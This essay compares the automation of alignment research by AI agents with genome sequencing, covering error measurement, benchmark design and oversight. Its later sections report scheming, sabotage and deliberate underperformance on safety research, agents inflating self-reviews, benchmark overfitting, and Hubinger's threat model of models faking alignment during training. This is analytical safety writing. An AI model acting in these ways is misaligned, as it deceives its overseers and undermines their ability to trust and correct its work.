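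Most of the mathematicians now emphasize understanding. In *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics*, Cohn (2026) argues that understanding was always the purpose of academic mathematics. He also argues that, in practice, people who need mathematics can't just ask for answers, because without understanding the subject they can't work out which questions to ask. Aaronson adds that mathematicians who understood the ideas in the new proofs could use them for other things, some of them practical.

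In *Owning Mathematics When Proofs Are Cheap*, Braverman (2026), who works at Princeton University, thinks mathematicians will have to decide openly which questions matter. They used to rely on difficulty for much of that judgment, since a theorem that nobody could prove for decades was presumably worth proving. If a machine can prove it on request, its difficulty is no longer much of a guide to its value. Braverman says that changing what mathematicians reward is therefore part of their job, although outsiders may accuse them of changing the criteria once machines can meet them.

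In *Mathematics of the Future*, Etingof and Gerovitch (2026) want mathematicians to interpret the many results AI produces and connect them with each other, repair and formalize the existing literature, and find better ways of explaining mathematics. They also propose research laboratories where people think together and carefully check what AI produces. They expect people to keep choosing and ranking questions, but concede that AI may eventually do that better too.

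Some researchers don't accept the emphasis on human understanding. In Proofs and Prompts' *AI and Mathematics* (2026), András Juhász of Oxford says that many mathematicians, himself included, fear for their jobs, and that recent statements often confuse this fear with the purpose of research. He would protect people's ability to explore mathematics but wouldn't save open problems for them to solve. Aaronson also objects to the idea that AI companies should leave such problems alone, since anyone may try to solve them.

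Juhász's warning applies to most of these essays, because they are by mathematicians arguing that mathematicians are still needed. Mathematicians can also more easily say that understanding is the point, since pure mathematics can take human understanding as its goal, whereas alignment research has to produce AI systems that behave as intended. Cohn's practical reason applies better to alignment, because someone who doesn't understand how one model was made safe will struggle to work out what to ask about the next.

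### What mathematicians have done so far

The actual changes are smaller than the proposed ones. Moshkovitz started reading the new proof the same night and found it almost impossible to follow without AI. She asked OpenAI's model what one component of the proof achieved, and it pieced the answer together from claims scattered through the paper. She still suspects that a more natural proof exists, based on a different way of encoding information. The AI proof did not settle whether it does, which is a question about understanding.

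Idrissi (2026), a mathematician in Paris, describes a longer-standing change in his own habits in *YAPOAI (Yet Another Post on AI)*. He uses language models to find references, suggest approaches, look for counterexamples and try to prove things. He has finally begun working through years of notes on ideas he had saved for later. When a model gives him a promising argument, he has two or three others look for mistakes and then reads it critically himself. He doesn't treat their agreement as a vote on whether the argument is correct, because the models' errors aren't independent. An alignment team that used several models as reviewers would need the same caution.

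Both cases fit the genomics record well, since Idrissi's notes and Moshkovitz's natural proof are old questions, as most of the geneticists' were.

Some people have changed jobs or subjects. Ken Ono, a number theorist, left academia for Axiom Math, an AI start-up, according to Quanta Magazine's *Is AI the End of Math As We Know It?* (2026). Aaronson announced a new course on AI alignment theory at his university before the October release, so those 372 results can't have prompted it. Etingof and Gerovitch name AI safety as a promising source of jobs for mathematicians, though examples of people who have taken that advice are still hard to find. If many did, alignment would gain people trained to work out definitions and arguments while agents took over much of its coding.

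Institutions have mostly begun by consulting and issuing statements. The theoretical computer scientists Rocco Servedio, Ran Canetti and Yuval Rabani are surveying their field on how FOCS, one of its two main conferences, should change. In September, Terence Tao and 24 other winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honors in mathematics, issued a declaration on the AI companies' conduct, which Tao published in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao, 2026). He wrote that the group had chosen speed over wider consultation.

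The shortage of visible change by December 2026 is weak evidence that mathematicians won't do what they propose, because it is too early to expect much more. The mathematicians were writing within days or weeks of the events, whereas Felsenfeld and Wetterstrand were looking back on two decades of genomics. Etingof and Gerovitch also expect their profession to change more slowly than AI does, because of high costs, limited access and institutional inertia.

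The comparison with genomics does not hold for credit. Geneticists could hand over sequencing and still publish the findings they wanted it for, but for mathematicians a new proof was itself the finding, and it was how they got jobs. In *The fall of the theorem economy*, which appeared before the autumn results, Bessis (2026) describes how credit already discouraged explanation. He announced what he considers his best theorem in a remark on a conference slide and hoped that someone younger would write it up. He now thinks that by claiming the result he had removed their reason to do so.

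AI has now created hundreds of such cases at once. If mathematicians get little credit for explaining a proof that already exists, many will look for something else to do, whatever they think the purpose of mathematics is. Etingof and Gerovitch want to move away from what they call an "ownership culture" of priority and publication records. They want departments to judge candidates by talks, discussion and collaborative work as well as papers. Alignment researchers would have a similar problem if AI agents did most of the experiments in their papers.

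### How newcomers learn

At Anthropic, new employees start with tasks that someone else has specified, such as fixing a button that doesn't work. With experience, they get a goal and work out the method themselves, and the most senior people decide which problems are worth working on. Claude is best at the specified tasks and weakest at choosing problems, so the easiest work to automate is the work that used to teach beginners enough to do the rest.

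Engineers noticed that they learned less about a system when Claude did the debugging. Someone who debugs a difficult problem by hand reads a lot of code that turns out to be irrelevant and learns from it how the whole system works, whereas Claude goes straight to the fault. One senior engineer credited years of writing software "the hard way" for being able to tell when Claude was wrong, and thought that someone starting now would need deliberate effort to develop the same skill. Another recalled Claude proposing a clever but dangerous solution of the kind a talented junior engineer might suggest, which only an experienced person would recognize as a problem.

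Anthropic calls this the "paradox of supervision" because people need coding skills to supervise Claude but may lose them by relying on it. Some staff weren't worried because they thought they could recover the skills if necessary, or that nobody would need them again. One said exploring ideas faster had helped them learn. But by 2026 another described days when everything broke and they realized they no longer knew what they had been doing.

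Newcomers may also talk less with senior colleagues. One senior engineer was sad that junior colleagues asked fewer questions, but admitted that they got better answers from Claude and learned faster. Those answers may not teach everything a colleague would. A senior researcher who is asked how to run an experiment might say it isn't worth running, whereas Mythos 5.1's biology testers found that the model tended to accept their framing instead of challenging it.

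In mathematics, some people worry about AI before they have their first job. Two days after the Navier–Stokes announcement, Ono told about 150 students, postdocs and professors at Berkeley that the profession they were entering might not exist by the time they graduated. The audience was angry and kept interrupting with questions. Etingof and Gerovitch report that some young people are already having second thoughts about mathematics. Tao has warned that AI puts young researchers at risk and has called for changes in how mathematicians evaluate and publish discoveries, according to Radar Digital's *Terence Tao warns of mathematics crisis with AI*.

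Braverman tells mathematicians that their years of training weren't wasted, because it gave them the judgment they now need. This reassures people who already have the training, but it also means that students still need some way to get it once machines can easily solve the problems that used to provide it. Etingof and Gerovitch suggest relying more on discussion, oral examinations and mentoring, which would show whether a student understands a proof regardless of who wrote it. Their plan would take much more of senior mathematicians' time than reading papers does.

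In genomics, by contrast, senior scientists couldn't check the new work, a gap that could close as younger scientists became senior. With AI agents, the older researchers have the skills to check the work, so the gap could widen as they retire.

Some of Anthropic's engineers occasionally solve a problem by hand to stay sharp, even when they know Claude could do it. A newcomer to alignment would need far more of this practice, and an employer or university would have to pay for the time they spend on experiments that an agent could finish sooner.

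## Which alignment tasks resemble sequencing

Genomics is a good guide to the future of alignment research only if the work that agents take over is like sequencing. Alignment researchers don't seem to have compared the two in any detail, so the comparison needs to be tested task by task. Three features of sequencing let geneticists hand it to machines and turn to other work.

The letters in a piece of DNA are in a definite order before anyone reads them, so two laboratories that sequence the same piece should get the same answer. If they don't, at least one has made a mistake.

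Geneticists also knew roughly how often sequencing machines were wrong, so someone who had never seen one could decide whether its output was good enough to use. JASON, a group of scientists that advises the US government, judged in its review of the Human Genome Project that measuring data quality was "almost as important as the sequence itself" (JASON, 1997).

Sequencing DNA was also separate from choosing the research question. A letter of DNA is the same whether a scientist studies cancer or evolution. *A “Quality-First” Credo for the Human Genome Project* (1998) argued that the project should aim for a sequence accurate enough that it would rarely mislead later scientists, rather than try to guess what they would ask.

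This separation was possible because the project held its sequence to a standard of accuracy that suited nearly all the questions other people would ask. As Felsenfeld, Peterson and colleagues (1999) pointed out in *Assessing the Quality of the DNA Sequence from The Human Genome Project*, a rough sequence might do for finding genes but would be little help in finding common single-letter variants. Those occur about once in 1,000 letters, so a sequence with errors at the same rate would contain about as many false variants as real ones.

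### How often a sequence is wrong

In the 1990s a sequencing machine produced a trace, which is a graph with a row of peaks, roughly one for each letter. A program called Phred turned the peaks into letters and estimated the chance that each letter was wrong. Ewing and Green (1998), in *Base-Calling of Automated Sequencer Traces Using Phred. II. Error Probabilities*, expressed that chance as a quality score:

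Q = −10 × log10(P)

Here P is the estimated probability of an error. A score of 20 (written Q20) means one error in 100 letters, Q30 means one in 1,000, and Q40 means one in 10,000.

Ewing and Green based Phred's error estimates on 18 pieces of DNA whose sequence geneticists already knew. They looked for features of the trace that went with mistakes. Four measures worked best, including how evenly the peaks were spaced and how tall the largest ignored peak was compared with the smallest one that Phred had read as a letter. They tabulated how often Phred was wrong at different values of these measures. Then they tested the table on 58 other pieces of DNA, from humans and a worm, and the predicted error rates matched the real ones.

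A score can be accurate on average and still not be much use. Suppose 10,000 letters in a million are wrong. A program that gives every letter a 1% chance of error is accurate on average, and so is one that identifies half the letters as having a 1.8% chance and the other half as having a 0.2% chance. Only the second helps a geneticist decide which letters to check, so Ewing and Green also tested how well a program distinguishes more reliable letters from less reliable ones.

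Phred's scores covered only mistakes in reading the peaks, so a high score didn't rule out that the laboratory had sequenced the wrong DNA. In the first tests, letters that scored 40 or more had too many errors. Ewing and Green found that some of these errors came from contamination with other DNA, or from fragments that had joined two separate parts of the genome.

The Human Genome Project allowed at most one error in 10,000 letters of finished sequence (a quality score of Q40). In Ewing and Green's tests, about 4% of the letters in single readings were wrong. Sequencing centers met the standard by reading each stretch of DNA several times and combining the results.

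Somebody still had to check whether the laboratories had met the standard. Publicly funded laboratories were supposed to release their data within 24 hours, without peer review, and few people would ever sequence the same stretch again to check it. So in 1997 the US National Human Genome Research Institute had its sequencing laboratories check each other's work. In the second round, two laboratories rechecked each of 37 pieces of DNA. By the harsher of the two reports, 22 pieces met the standard and three had more than one error in 2,000 letters. One piece turned out to be the wrong DNA.

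The two checkers usually agreed about how good a piece was, but they often disagreed about which letters were wrong. Felsenfeld and colleagues also report that more than half of the single-letter errors seemed to come from people editing the sequence by hand, even though sequencing was the most automated part of genomics.

In 2004, Schmutz, Wheeler and colleagues published a much larger check, *Quality assessment of the human genome sequence*. They resequenced 197 pieces from seven centers and combined the new readings with the old. About one letter in 54,000 was wrong. The three largest centers had done better than the four smaller ones, so after allowing for how much each had contributed, they estimated fewer than one error in 100,000 letters, which is ten times better than the standard.

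They warned against applying this figure to the whole genome because they hadn't sampled the earliest and latest work, which probably had more errors. The centers whose work they sequenced again had produced 55% of the genome. Another 39% got only a computer recheck, which misses some errors that new readings would reveal, and nobody checked the last 6%. So even the error rate was uncertain, but geneticists knew where most of the uncertainty came from.

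### What would be the quality score of an alignment finding?

Suppose an AI agent reports that a new training method makes a model less deceptive. Researchers can check some parts of that claim much as geneticists checked sequences. Another agent can rerun the code to see whether it does what the report describes. Repeated training runs show how much the deception score varies by chance.

The remaining part is to determine whether the score fell because the model deceives people less. Phred's error rates came from comparing the DNA letters it identified with sequences geneticists had already finished. Deception research has no large collection of findings that everyone agrees are right or wrong, so nobody can count how often an agent's conclusions are mistaken.

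Researchers can build small collections of this kind. Sheshadri and colleagues did so by planting hidden behaviors in models, then counted how often an agent found them. Carlsmith proposes keeping a recent scientific result out of a model's training data, then seeing whether people outside the specialty can reach it with the model's help. Carlsmith also proposes putting subtle mistakes into philosophical arguments, finding people who miss them, and testing whether AI assistance helps them notice.

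Tests like these would produce percentages only for the mistakes that somebody thought to plant, and an agent's ordinary mistakes about deception might look nothing like those. Ewing and Green could count the mistakes Phred made in ordinary use because the finished sequence exposed nearly all of them.

An alignment organization could also copy the laboratories' spot checks. The second round used 37 of the 420 available pieces, or about one in eleven. The organization could pick one in eleven of its agents' findings at random and pay an independent team to spend as long as necessary trying to overturn each one. The share overturned would give a rough error rate for the rest. This would take a lot of work, as it did for the laboratories. Felsenfeld and colleagues call the exchanges "an enormous amount of work" for centers already at full capacity, and they suggest a single specialized center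 for quality checks instead.

The mistakes of independent teams would also have to be unrelated. Suppose each reading of a DNA letter is wrong 1% of the time and the errors are unrelated. If a laboratory goes by the majority of three readings, it will be wrong at most about three times in 10,000. But if half of the errors affect every reading of the same letter, the error rate can't fall below 0.5%, no matter how many readings the laboratory makes.

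Geneticists had a version of this problem when they checked a copied piece of DNA by comparing it with overlapping copies. *A “Quality-First” Credo for the Human Genome Project* notes that such comparisons can't reveal a fault that occurs in nearly all the copies, though experience suggested that such faults were rare.

Asking the same model to reread a finding five times gives much less protection against error than reading a letter of DNA five times. *A Sober Look at Agentic Misalignment in Automated Workflows* (2026) found that agents reviewing their own work mostly rated it 4 or 5, even when it had failed. The paper's explanation is that the reviewer has the same learned assumptions as the agent that did the work, so it finds reasons to accept a mistake. Reviews that used a weak-to-strong method separated failures from successes better. Bowkis and colleagues expect different AI systems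 to share errors too, because the systems share training data and methods.

### Seven tasks compared

| Task | Is there a definite thing to read? | Is the error rate known? | Is it separate from the choice of question? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding and running experiments | Yes, once someone has specified the experiment | For chance variation between runs, but not for subtle mistakes | Mostly |
| Tuning methods against benchmarks | Yes, the score | For the score, but not for the property it stands for | Yes, once people have fixed the benchmarks |
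| Large-scale behavioral audits | The model's replies, but not always whether they are bad | Only for planted faults | Partly |
| Labeling a model's internal features | The activity, but not what it means | For simple concepts | Mostly |
| Building benchmarks | No | No | No |
| Threat models | No | No | No |
| Judging whether results hold for stronger models | Not until the stronger model exists | No | Partly |

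Coding and running experiments resembles sequencing most closely. Once someone has specified which models to train, on what data and with which test, the experiment has a correct result. The match isn't perfect because a specification leaves out small decisions, and an agent can make a bad one without any error message. This is like loading the wrong DNA into a sequencer.

Tuning methods against benchmarks looks just as good in the table, as long as the score is all anyone wants to know. But a method can raise the score without improving the property the benchmark is meant to measure. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, agents that worked with a single benchmark often found methods that did almost nothing on other benchmarks for the same fault.

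#### Audits and internal features

Large-scale behavioral audits are closest to sequencing in their output, a store of data. Carlsmith imagines huge automated collections of tests that record how a model behaves in a wide range of situations. Other AI systems would then search the records for patterns, look for principles that predict those patterns, and find out how different kinds of training change them. Researchers could keep the records and return to them later with new questions, as geneticists did with genomes.

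Unlike a genome, however, a model's behavior has no end. After reading three billion letters, a geneticist can say what share of the genome is still missing. An auditor can't say what share of a model's behavior has been covered, because nobody can list every situation the model might meet. Whoever picks the situations also decides part of what the audit tests, so an audit that never puts a model under financial pressure won't show how it behaves in those conditions.

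A model's internal activity is in one way easier to read than DNA, because it is already stored as numbers in a computer. Researchers can copy the numbers without error, change any of them, and see what happens. Carlsmith thinks people should therefore be much more optimistic about interpretability than about neuroscience. He notes that even Eliezer Yudkowsky, who is known for doubting that people can evaluate alignment research, seems to make an exception for interpretability because people can see whether the results are good.

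The difficult part is measuring how often the labels are wrong, especially for the concepts that matter more to safety. If an agent labels a feature "text in Portuguese", anyone can test the label by collecting new Portuguese sentences and counting how many fail to activate the feature. Testing the label "deception" requires sentences that are certainly deceptive and others that certainly aren't, which are harder to collect.

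#### Benchmarks, threats and stronger models

Unlike a genome, a benchmark doesn't exist until someone builds it. Building one means deciding what it should measure, so the work can't be separated from choosing the question. The same is true of a threat model, which is an account of how an AI system might come to cause serious harm. A threat model is also hard to check because the harm hasn't happened, so researchers can test parts of the account but can't compare the whole account with events.

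Judging whether results hold for stronger models is an unusual case because there will eventually be an answer, but people need it beforehand. Carlsmith suggests practicing on jumps that researchers can check. For example, if people can grade physics problems at difficulty levels 1 and 2 but not at level 3, they can train a model on level 1, test it on level 2, and use the result as evidence about level 3.

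Phred provided similar evidence. Geneticists trusted individual letters without checking them, based on how often Phred had been right about similar peaks. Alignment researchers could collect a similar record by reviewing several generations of models and counting how often a method that worked on one also worked on the next.

Ewing and Green had millions of letters to count, though, while there have been only a handful of model generations, and the next may differ in a way that matters. Carlsmith accepts that new abilities can bring new problems, and that a model might become able to mislead the people testing it. But he doesn't think this makes prediction hopeless. As an example, he is confident that an acquaintance won't stab him with a butcher knife, even though he has never handed that person one as a test.

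Tests that measure only what a model can do should carry over to its successors better than tests of what it is inclined to do. Researchers can run the same capability test on a new model and read off the score. With a test of inclinations, a change in training may alter what the test measures, so someone has to judge whether it still works.

### Two ways to divide alignment research

The tasks in the table that resemble sequencing are mostly the ones Carlsmith would expect agents to do well, though he sorts research differently, by how people can check it. His three categories are number-go-up research, normal science, and conceptual work.

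Number-go-up research tries to improve a score, for example by making a model better at predicting internet text or less sycophantic. In normal science, people ask whether an experiment was well done, whether the interpretation fits the other data, and what to try next. These questions are fuzzier than whether a score went up, but scientists have a good record of settling them. Carlsmith says this is because experiments keep correcting people's ideas and mathematicians can check each other's proofs.

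He thinks sciences do worse when they lack these advantages. Neuroscientists have limited access to living brains, and economists often can't run controlled experiments. Most experimental alignment research does well by this standard. Researchers can run a model as many times as they like, at the speed of a computer, and often with much less computing power than it takes to make models more capable.

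Conceptual research has neither advantage. Carlsmith's main examples from outside alignment are philosophy, predictions about the future, and some political debate. Disagreements there can last for centuries. He isn't sure conceptual work will be harder to automate in practice. He notes that it doesn't have to wait for experiments, and by April 2025 he already found AI models useful for discussing philosophy. He worries more about whether anyone could tell if the results were good.

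In Carlsmith's scheme, sequencing would be closest to number-go-up research, and most of the work geneticists moved to would be normal science. Geneticists who turned to mutation rates or gene regulation could still run experiments to find out whether they were right. That is encouraging for genomics but less so for alignment, where some of the remaining work is conceptual.

*Three types of automated alignment work* (Cotton-Barratt, 2026) sorts alignment work by what it would take to automate it. Two of its types, empirical and conceptual research, cover much the same work as Carlsmith's. The third, direct alignment work, is making a particular AI system more aligned.

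He describes empirical research as science and direct work as engineering. Direct work includes checking a model's training data for harmful examples, monitoring the model during training, and training it on another AI system's judgments of its answers. In the most extreme case he imagines, an AI system that is already fairly well aligned takes part in its own further training. Nothing in sequencing corresponds to this, because reading a genome doesn't change it, and the nearest equivalent in medicine would be treating the patient.

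Cotton-Barratt classes benchmark design as conceptual research, although he admits that today it is closely tied to experiments and often the hardest part of them. One reason is that it is easy to imagine automating the rest of the experimental work without it. Running alignment experiments takes nearly the same skills as running capabilities experiments, so AI agents will learn to run them whether or not alignment researchers help. Those skills don't include deciding what would be a good measure of honesty, and no reliable signal shows whether a new measure is an improvement.

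His other reason is that if agents will soon do a great deal of experimental work anyway, researchers gain less by speeding it up than by supplying what the agents need, such as a clearer specification of which metrics to improve. Someone who counts benchmark design as part of empirical research could miss this and expect benchmark design to get easier along with everything else.

The two schemes may disagree about some benchmarks. If later experiments can show that a benchmark for reward hacking predicts what models do in real use, Carlsmith would count designing it as normal science. A benchmark for deception by a future model is different because no experiment can test it yet. So agents may take over some benchmark design fairly soon, beginning with the benchmarks that researchers can check against real use.

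### Does ordinary science also depend on conceptual work?

One objection to Carlsmith is that normal science can't be cleanly separated from conceptual work, because scientists do conceptual work all the time. For example, sources disagree about how long brain cells take to reabsorb a neurotransmitter, a chemical that carries signals between them. Some give about 1 millisecond and others about 10.

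The critic thinks the method that gives 1 millisecond measures how quickly the chemical disappears from the gap between the cells, and that its users assume the cells have reabsorbed it. If most of the chemical drifts out of the gap instead, the figure is wrong for reabsorption even though it is repeatable. A scientist who believed only in experiments would repeat both measurements, get the same two numbers, and might conclude that the answer depends on the method. Noticing the fault takes thought about what the experiment measures, and the critic expects some well-known alignment experiments to have the same fault.

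Carlsmith replies that his categories depend only on how people can evaluate the work. If an AI system suggested that the chemical was drifting away, scientists could probably design an experiment to test this, so the question would stay within normal science, however clever the suggestion was. He adds that companies that want AI to do biology or physics will also need it to produce such ideas, so alignment researchers won't be the only ones working on the problem.

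The critic answers that when an AI system reports a flaw in a study, people can usually check whether the flaw is real, but when it reports that the study looks fine, they can't check that it has missed nothing. Carlsmith regards this as a general difficulty in getting good suggestions from AI, including suggestions for better ways to build AI.

Early spot checks of DNA sequences were good at finding wrong letters, but they couldn't show whether there were gaps between the pieces that laboratories had sequenced. Felsenfeld and colleagues expected that finding gaps would take a different method, such as comparing the sequence with a physical map of the DNA. Even in genomics, omissions were harder to find than errors, but geneticists could still look for them because they had the DNA to compare with. Alignment researchers have nothing similar to check a list of the ways an AI system might fail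 against.

### Where the comparison breaks

Sequencing machines produce data, but most of the agents in the 2026 experiments produced methods that they had tuned to a score. When an agent tries 150 training methods and keeps the one that scores best, the selection inflates the score. Sequencing doesn't have this problem, because labs don't choose readings by which bases they contain.

Phred's scores would have become less reliable under the same treatment, and on a small scale they did. Schmutz and colleagues found positions where several good readings had the correct letter but the finished sequence had a wrong one. In most of these cases, the letter had been picked by its quality score, and a single faulty copy of the DNA had received a high enough score to override the correct readings.

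Data also stays useful longer than a method. Researchers can use a genome sequenced in 2010 to study a question they think of today. A training method that suits one model may not suit its replacement, although the best methods in Chen and colleagues' experiment did carry over to somewhat larger models. Audits and feature labels are more like sequencing in this respect because they leave records. But each record describes one model, which its developer may retire within a year, while the human genome will be much the same in a century.

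In automated alignment research, the instrument is also the same kind of thing as the object it studies. An agent that studies a language model usually runs on a language model too, often one from the same company. If the company's training makes its models exaggerate their success, the model under test may exaggerate and the agent checking it may fail to flag it. In sequencing, by contrast, a harmful mutation in a patient's DNA doesn't cause a fault in the machine that reads it.

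Carlsmith considers a worse possibility he calls scheming, in which an AI system secretly pursuing its own aims might sabotage the research or hold back its best work. Physicists and biologists have a good record of catching honest mistakes, but they have rarely had colleagues who wanted the field to fail. In April 2025, Carlsmith thought it quite unlikely that the models of the time were scheming. He also expects sabotage to be harder in experimental work than in conceptual work, where researchers can't test a clever argument by experiment. OpenAI's report of a model that deliberately did safety research badly makes the concern more practical, whatever the reason for the model's behavior.

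It is also an advantage that the research agent is the same kind of system as the models being studied. Researchers can test the agent with the tools they use on other models, and look inside it while it works. If they learn how to make models more honest, they can use the same methods to make the agent more honest.

Mistakes in the two fields have different consequences. JASON expected scientists to sequence much of the genome again, piece by piece, which would correct many of the errors. When a training run meant to make a model more capable fails, an AI company loses money and can try again. Carlsmith points out that if the case for a dangerous system's safety has a critical flaw, researchers might not get a second attempt. An error rate of one in 100 could be excellent for choosing which training methods to try next but far too high for deciding whether to release such a system.

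Geneticists also had more than ten years to argue about what counted as a good sequence and how to measure it before the price began to fall steeply in about 2008. A workshop recommended the limit of one error in 10,000 letters in the spring of 1996, and the project's international strategy meeting confirmed it the following February. Laboratories were checking each other by the end of 1997, and the large independent check came out in 2004.

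Alignment research may change within months. In April 2026, Wen and colleagues reported on agents that worked on one alignment problem, and by August Chen and colleagues had covered ten. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher in 15 months. Carlsmith thinks it would be extremely dangerous to rush through a large amount of automated alignment research while AI is improving very fast, and he wants companies to slow down enough to leave time for that research. Without that time, alignment researchers would have to agree on how to measure the error rate of agents' findings while agents were already producing most of the field's findings.

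## The questions that would become central

Wen and colleagues built their research agents partly to free researchers from well-specified problems, which they write take time from the vaguer and riskier ones that most need human judgment. They expect designing evaluations to be the next bottleneck. Other researchers have proposed more candidates, mostly in essays and research plans. These are evidence of what people think will matter, but not of what they will do.

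### What should researchers measure?

Wen and colleagues want combinations of data, models and metrics that agents can work against for a long time without overfitting, which means learning the quirks of a test instead of the skill it is meant to measure. Designers first have to define what they are measuring. Chen and colleagues, for example, define deception as stating, under pressure, something the model knows to be false, so a benchmark for deception has to establish what the model believes as well as what it says. If the designers get the beliefs wrong, honest mistakes will count as lies, and agents could improve the score just by making the model better informed. Designers can look for such faults by running agents on a draft benchmark, reading the methods that score best, and checking whether the gains also appear on other people's tests.

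Even good benchmarks mostly measure particular failures, so a model that passes them may still have faults they don't test for. When Anthropic announced the work of Chen and colleagues, it called measuring the success of alignment research "enormously challenging" and pointed instead to tools that quantify common failures.

Cotton-Barratt also wants people to work on metrics, but he thinks researchers could plausibly be better at devising training that produces aligned systems than at measuring whether it has worked. If so, agents that maximized the best available metric might produce a worse model than people would by following their best guess about training, and nobody could tell from the scores.

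People may not choose the metrics for long. Bowkis and colleagues expect agents to start proposing their own, and any hidden flaw in a metric then affects all the research that tries to score well on it.

### Do results hold for stronger models and unlisted failures?

Agents usually search for methods on small models because those experiments take less compute. Wen and colleagues found that some approaches mostly failed because their small models weren't capable enough. One was reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts. These approaches might work on more capable models, so an agent may discard the method that would have suited a large model best. Methods that work on small models can also fail on large ones. Predicting which methods will work on larger models requires repeated tests at several sizes, which agents can run, and then a judgment about whether the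 results will hold at sizes nobody has built.

Even a single model no longer has one fixed level of ability. According to James Tillman's *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling* (Forethought, 2026), early reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 seem to have stopped improving once they thought for longer than they ever had in training, but some newer models keep improving well beyond that point. A customer with a large budget can therefore get abilities that never appeared during training, and an evaluator who spends $100 on each task learns little about what the model could do with $100,000. Tillman expects this to make dangerous abilities much harder to rule out.

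In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), originally a memo to colleagues at Anthropic, Hubinger worries most about failures that nobody has listed. Hubinger thinks current models are pretty well aligned and that researchers can fix faults they can detect, but expects them to lose two advantages as models become more capable. People can still read what a model did and tell whether it was wrong, and badly behaved models have been easy to catch because they often write out their intentions and reveal their misbehavior in invented scenarios.

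In early 2024 he set out three ways that training could produce a misaligned model and roughly estimated the chance that each would be catastrophic. He put the chance at 5–10% for the initial training on large amounts of text, and has since lowered it to 1–5%. He put it at 10–15% for later training that brings out a misaligned character, one of the many a model can imitate. Researchers have already seen mild versions of this, but he thinks a smarter model could imitate characters that are much better at hiding.

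His largest figure, 20–25%, was for training on long tasks in the real world, such as running a company. Gathering money and influence helps with almost any such task, so training would reward it. An agent with long-term goals would also have a reason to fake good behavior during training, so that training wouldn't change those goals. When he wrote in November 2025, companies had done little of this training, so he could conclude little from the fact that nothing had gone wrong.

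A commenter on Hubinger's post disagrees with him and considers the evidence so far informative. The commenter argues that today's systems show intelligence doesn't always look like ruthless optimization, and that because they start out mostly benign, it would take an enormous amount of selection to make them dangerous. The two disagree about how much training on long tasks can change a model that began by learning from human text. More experience with current chatbots won't settle this if companies haven't yet done the training Hubinger fears.

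*Bringing more expertise to bear on alignment* describes two worlds that correspond roughly to these positions. In "Basinland", a model that starts out close to being aligned tends to move closer, so people only need to find a good starting point and automated methods can do the rest. In the other world, a system smarter than its overseers has an incentive to get around them, so defenses must hold in the worst case, and a partial solution can be dangerous because it makes people feel safe. If the world is like Basinland, alignment may need mostly routine research.

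For the harder world, Hubinger recommends work on model organisms, which are models that researchers deliberately give a fault to study. Researchers know what the fault is, so they can tell whether a treatment has removed it. He wants the next model organisms to come from training on long tasks, so that people can study the problem before it appears in a commercial model. He also wants a science of generalization, in which researchers predict how a model will turn out before they train it. Agents could run most of these experiments and score the predictions. People would still have to decide whether an artificial fault is enough like a natural one.

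### How do people check research they can't read or follow?

Chen and colleagues' agents proposed 1,601 methods. A person reading one an hour would need about 40 working weeks to finish. The agents cost roughly $4 an hour to run, while the team paid its human researchers $150 an hour, so reading the research can easily cost more than producing it.

The short papers that the agents wrote before training were partly meant to help with this. An AI monitor rejected any paper that differed from the code or left out a detail needed to repeat the work. This makes any one method much easier to examine, but it doesn't help anyone choose which methods to examine. Wen and colleagues also value the agents' complete logs, since human researchers rarely publish their failures. The logs could keep other people from repeating failed approaches, though they also add to the material people have to review.

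People may be unable to follow some results however much time they have. Wen and colleagues could still understand their agents' ideas, but they expect that to change if agents learn only from scores. Science would then be "no longer about understanding but merely hill-climbing", and they suggest training agents to make their work legible. But if people reward explanations that seem clear to them, an agent may learn to write a persuasive but wrong explanation of why something works.

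Many researchers hope to solve this with scalable oversight, which means techniques for supervising systems more capable than the supervisor. Several of these techniques break one hard judgment into easier ones. In a debate between two AI systems, for example, a person might need to settle only the point on which the argument depends. Bowkis and colleagues worry that some of the pieces will also be hard to judge. Someone might have to decide how much an experiment on a model organism reveals about the next commercial model, and experts could disagree about that as much as about the original question. Breaking up the task still helps if each piece is easier to judge than the whole, but Bowkis and colleagues consider it an open question how often that is true in alignment.

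Sequent, a nonprofit founded in 2026 by researchers from the UK AI Security Institute and the research group Timaeus, wants to use theory as an extra filter. Its founders write that "a proof is worth a thousand experiments". They hope to prove that a training method such as debate would make unsafe behavior rare enough, given certain assumptions and enough training, and then to bring real training as close to those assumptions as they can. They don't expect to prove that a real neural network is safe. Even if honest debate is the best strategy in theory, practical training might never reach it, so they also need a theory of how networks learn.

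An agent's false result would then be accepted only if it passed both an experiment and a theoretical check. In the earlier example of an agent that tested 1,000 ideas, 49 of its 69 apparent successes were false. A theoretical check that caught four in five of the false successes and passed all the real ones would leave about ten false ones. It would catch far fewer if the theory and the experiment shared a mistaken assumption.

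Hubinger puts more hope in interpretability. A more capable model can be better at acting aligned during a test, but it isn't clear that it can also be better at not thinking about the act. If it can't, researchers who can read a model's internal activity would keep a source of feedback that they lose when they watch only its behavior.

### What should AI systems be aimed at?

Researchers have to say what an aligned model would be like before they can measure whether a model is aligned. *Giving AIs safe motivations* (Carlsmith, 2025) starts with a modest aim, the first of four steps, which is to make an AI system follow instructions on "safe inputs", situations where it couldn't succeed in going rogue. The difficulty is getting the same behavior on dangerous inputs, where it could succeed.

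Carlsmith also argues that an AI with alien motives can still follow instructions safely in the situations that matter. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* (Carlsmith, 2025) is partly a reply to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. If Carlsmith is right, researchers have a narrower target than all of human values, and they can test more of it by experiment.

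Any long and complicated training process will probably push a model in some wrong directions, so Hubinger wants to give the model a well-defined good character that can withstand this. He draws on an experiment in which researchers gave a model documents about a kind of AI with a list of bad habits, then trained it on some of those habits. The model picked up the others as well. He hopes good traits spread the same way, so that people could train the ones they can check and the model would pick up the rest without direct training.

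Agents can run such experiments but can't show which character is right, because that is a conceptual question. An agent could produce a hundred definitions of an aligned model in an afternoon, but people would still have to read and argue about them.

### How does the evidence add up?

Even with good measures, results that seem to carry over, and an agreed aim, researchers would still have to combine everything into one overall safety assessment. Bowkis and colleagues think this is where automated alignment research could go most badly wrong, even if no agent is trying to sabotage it.

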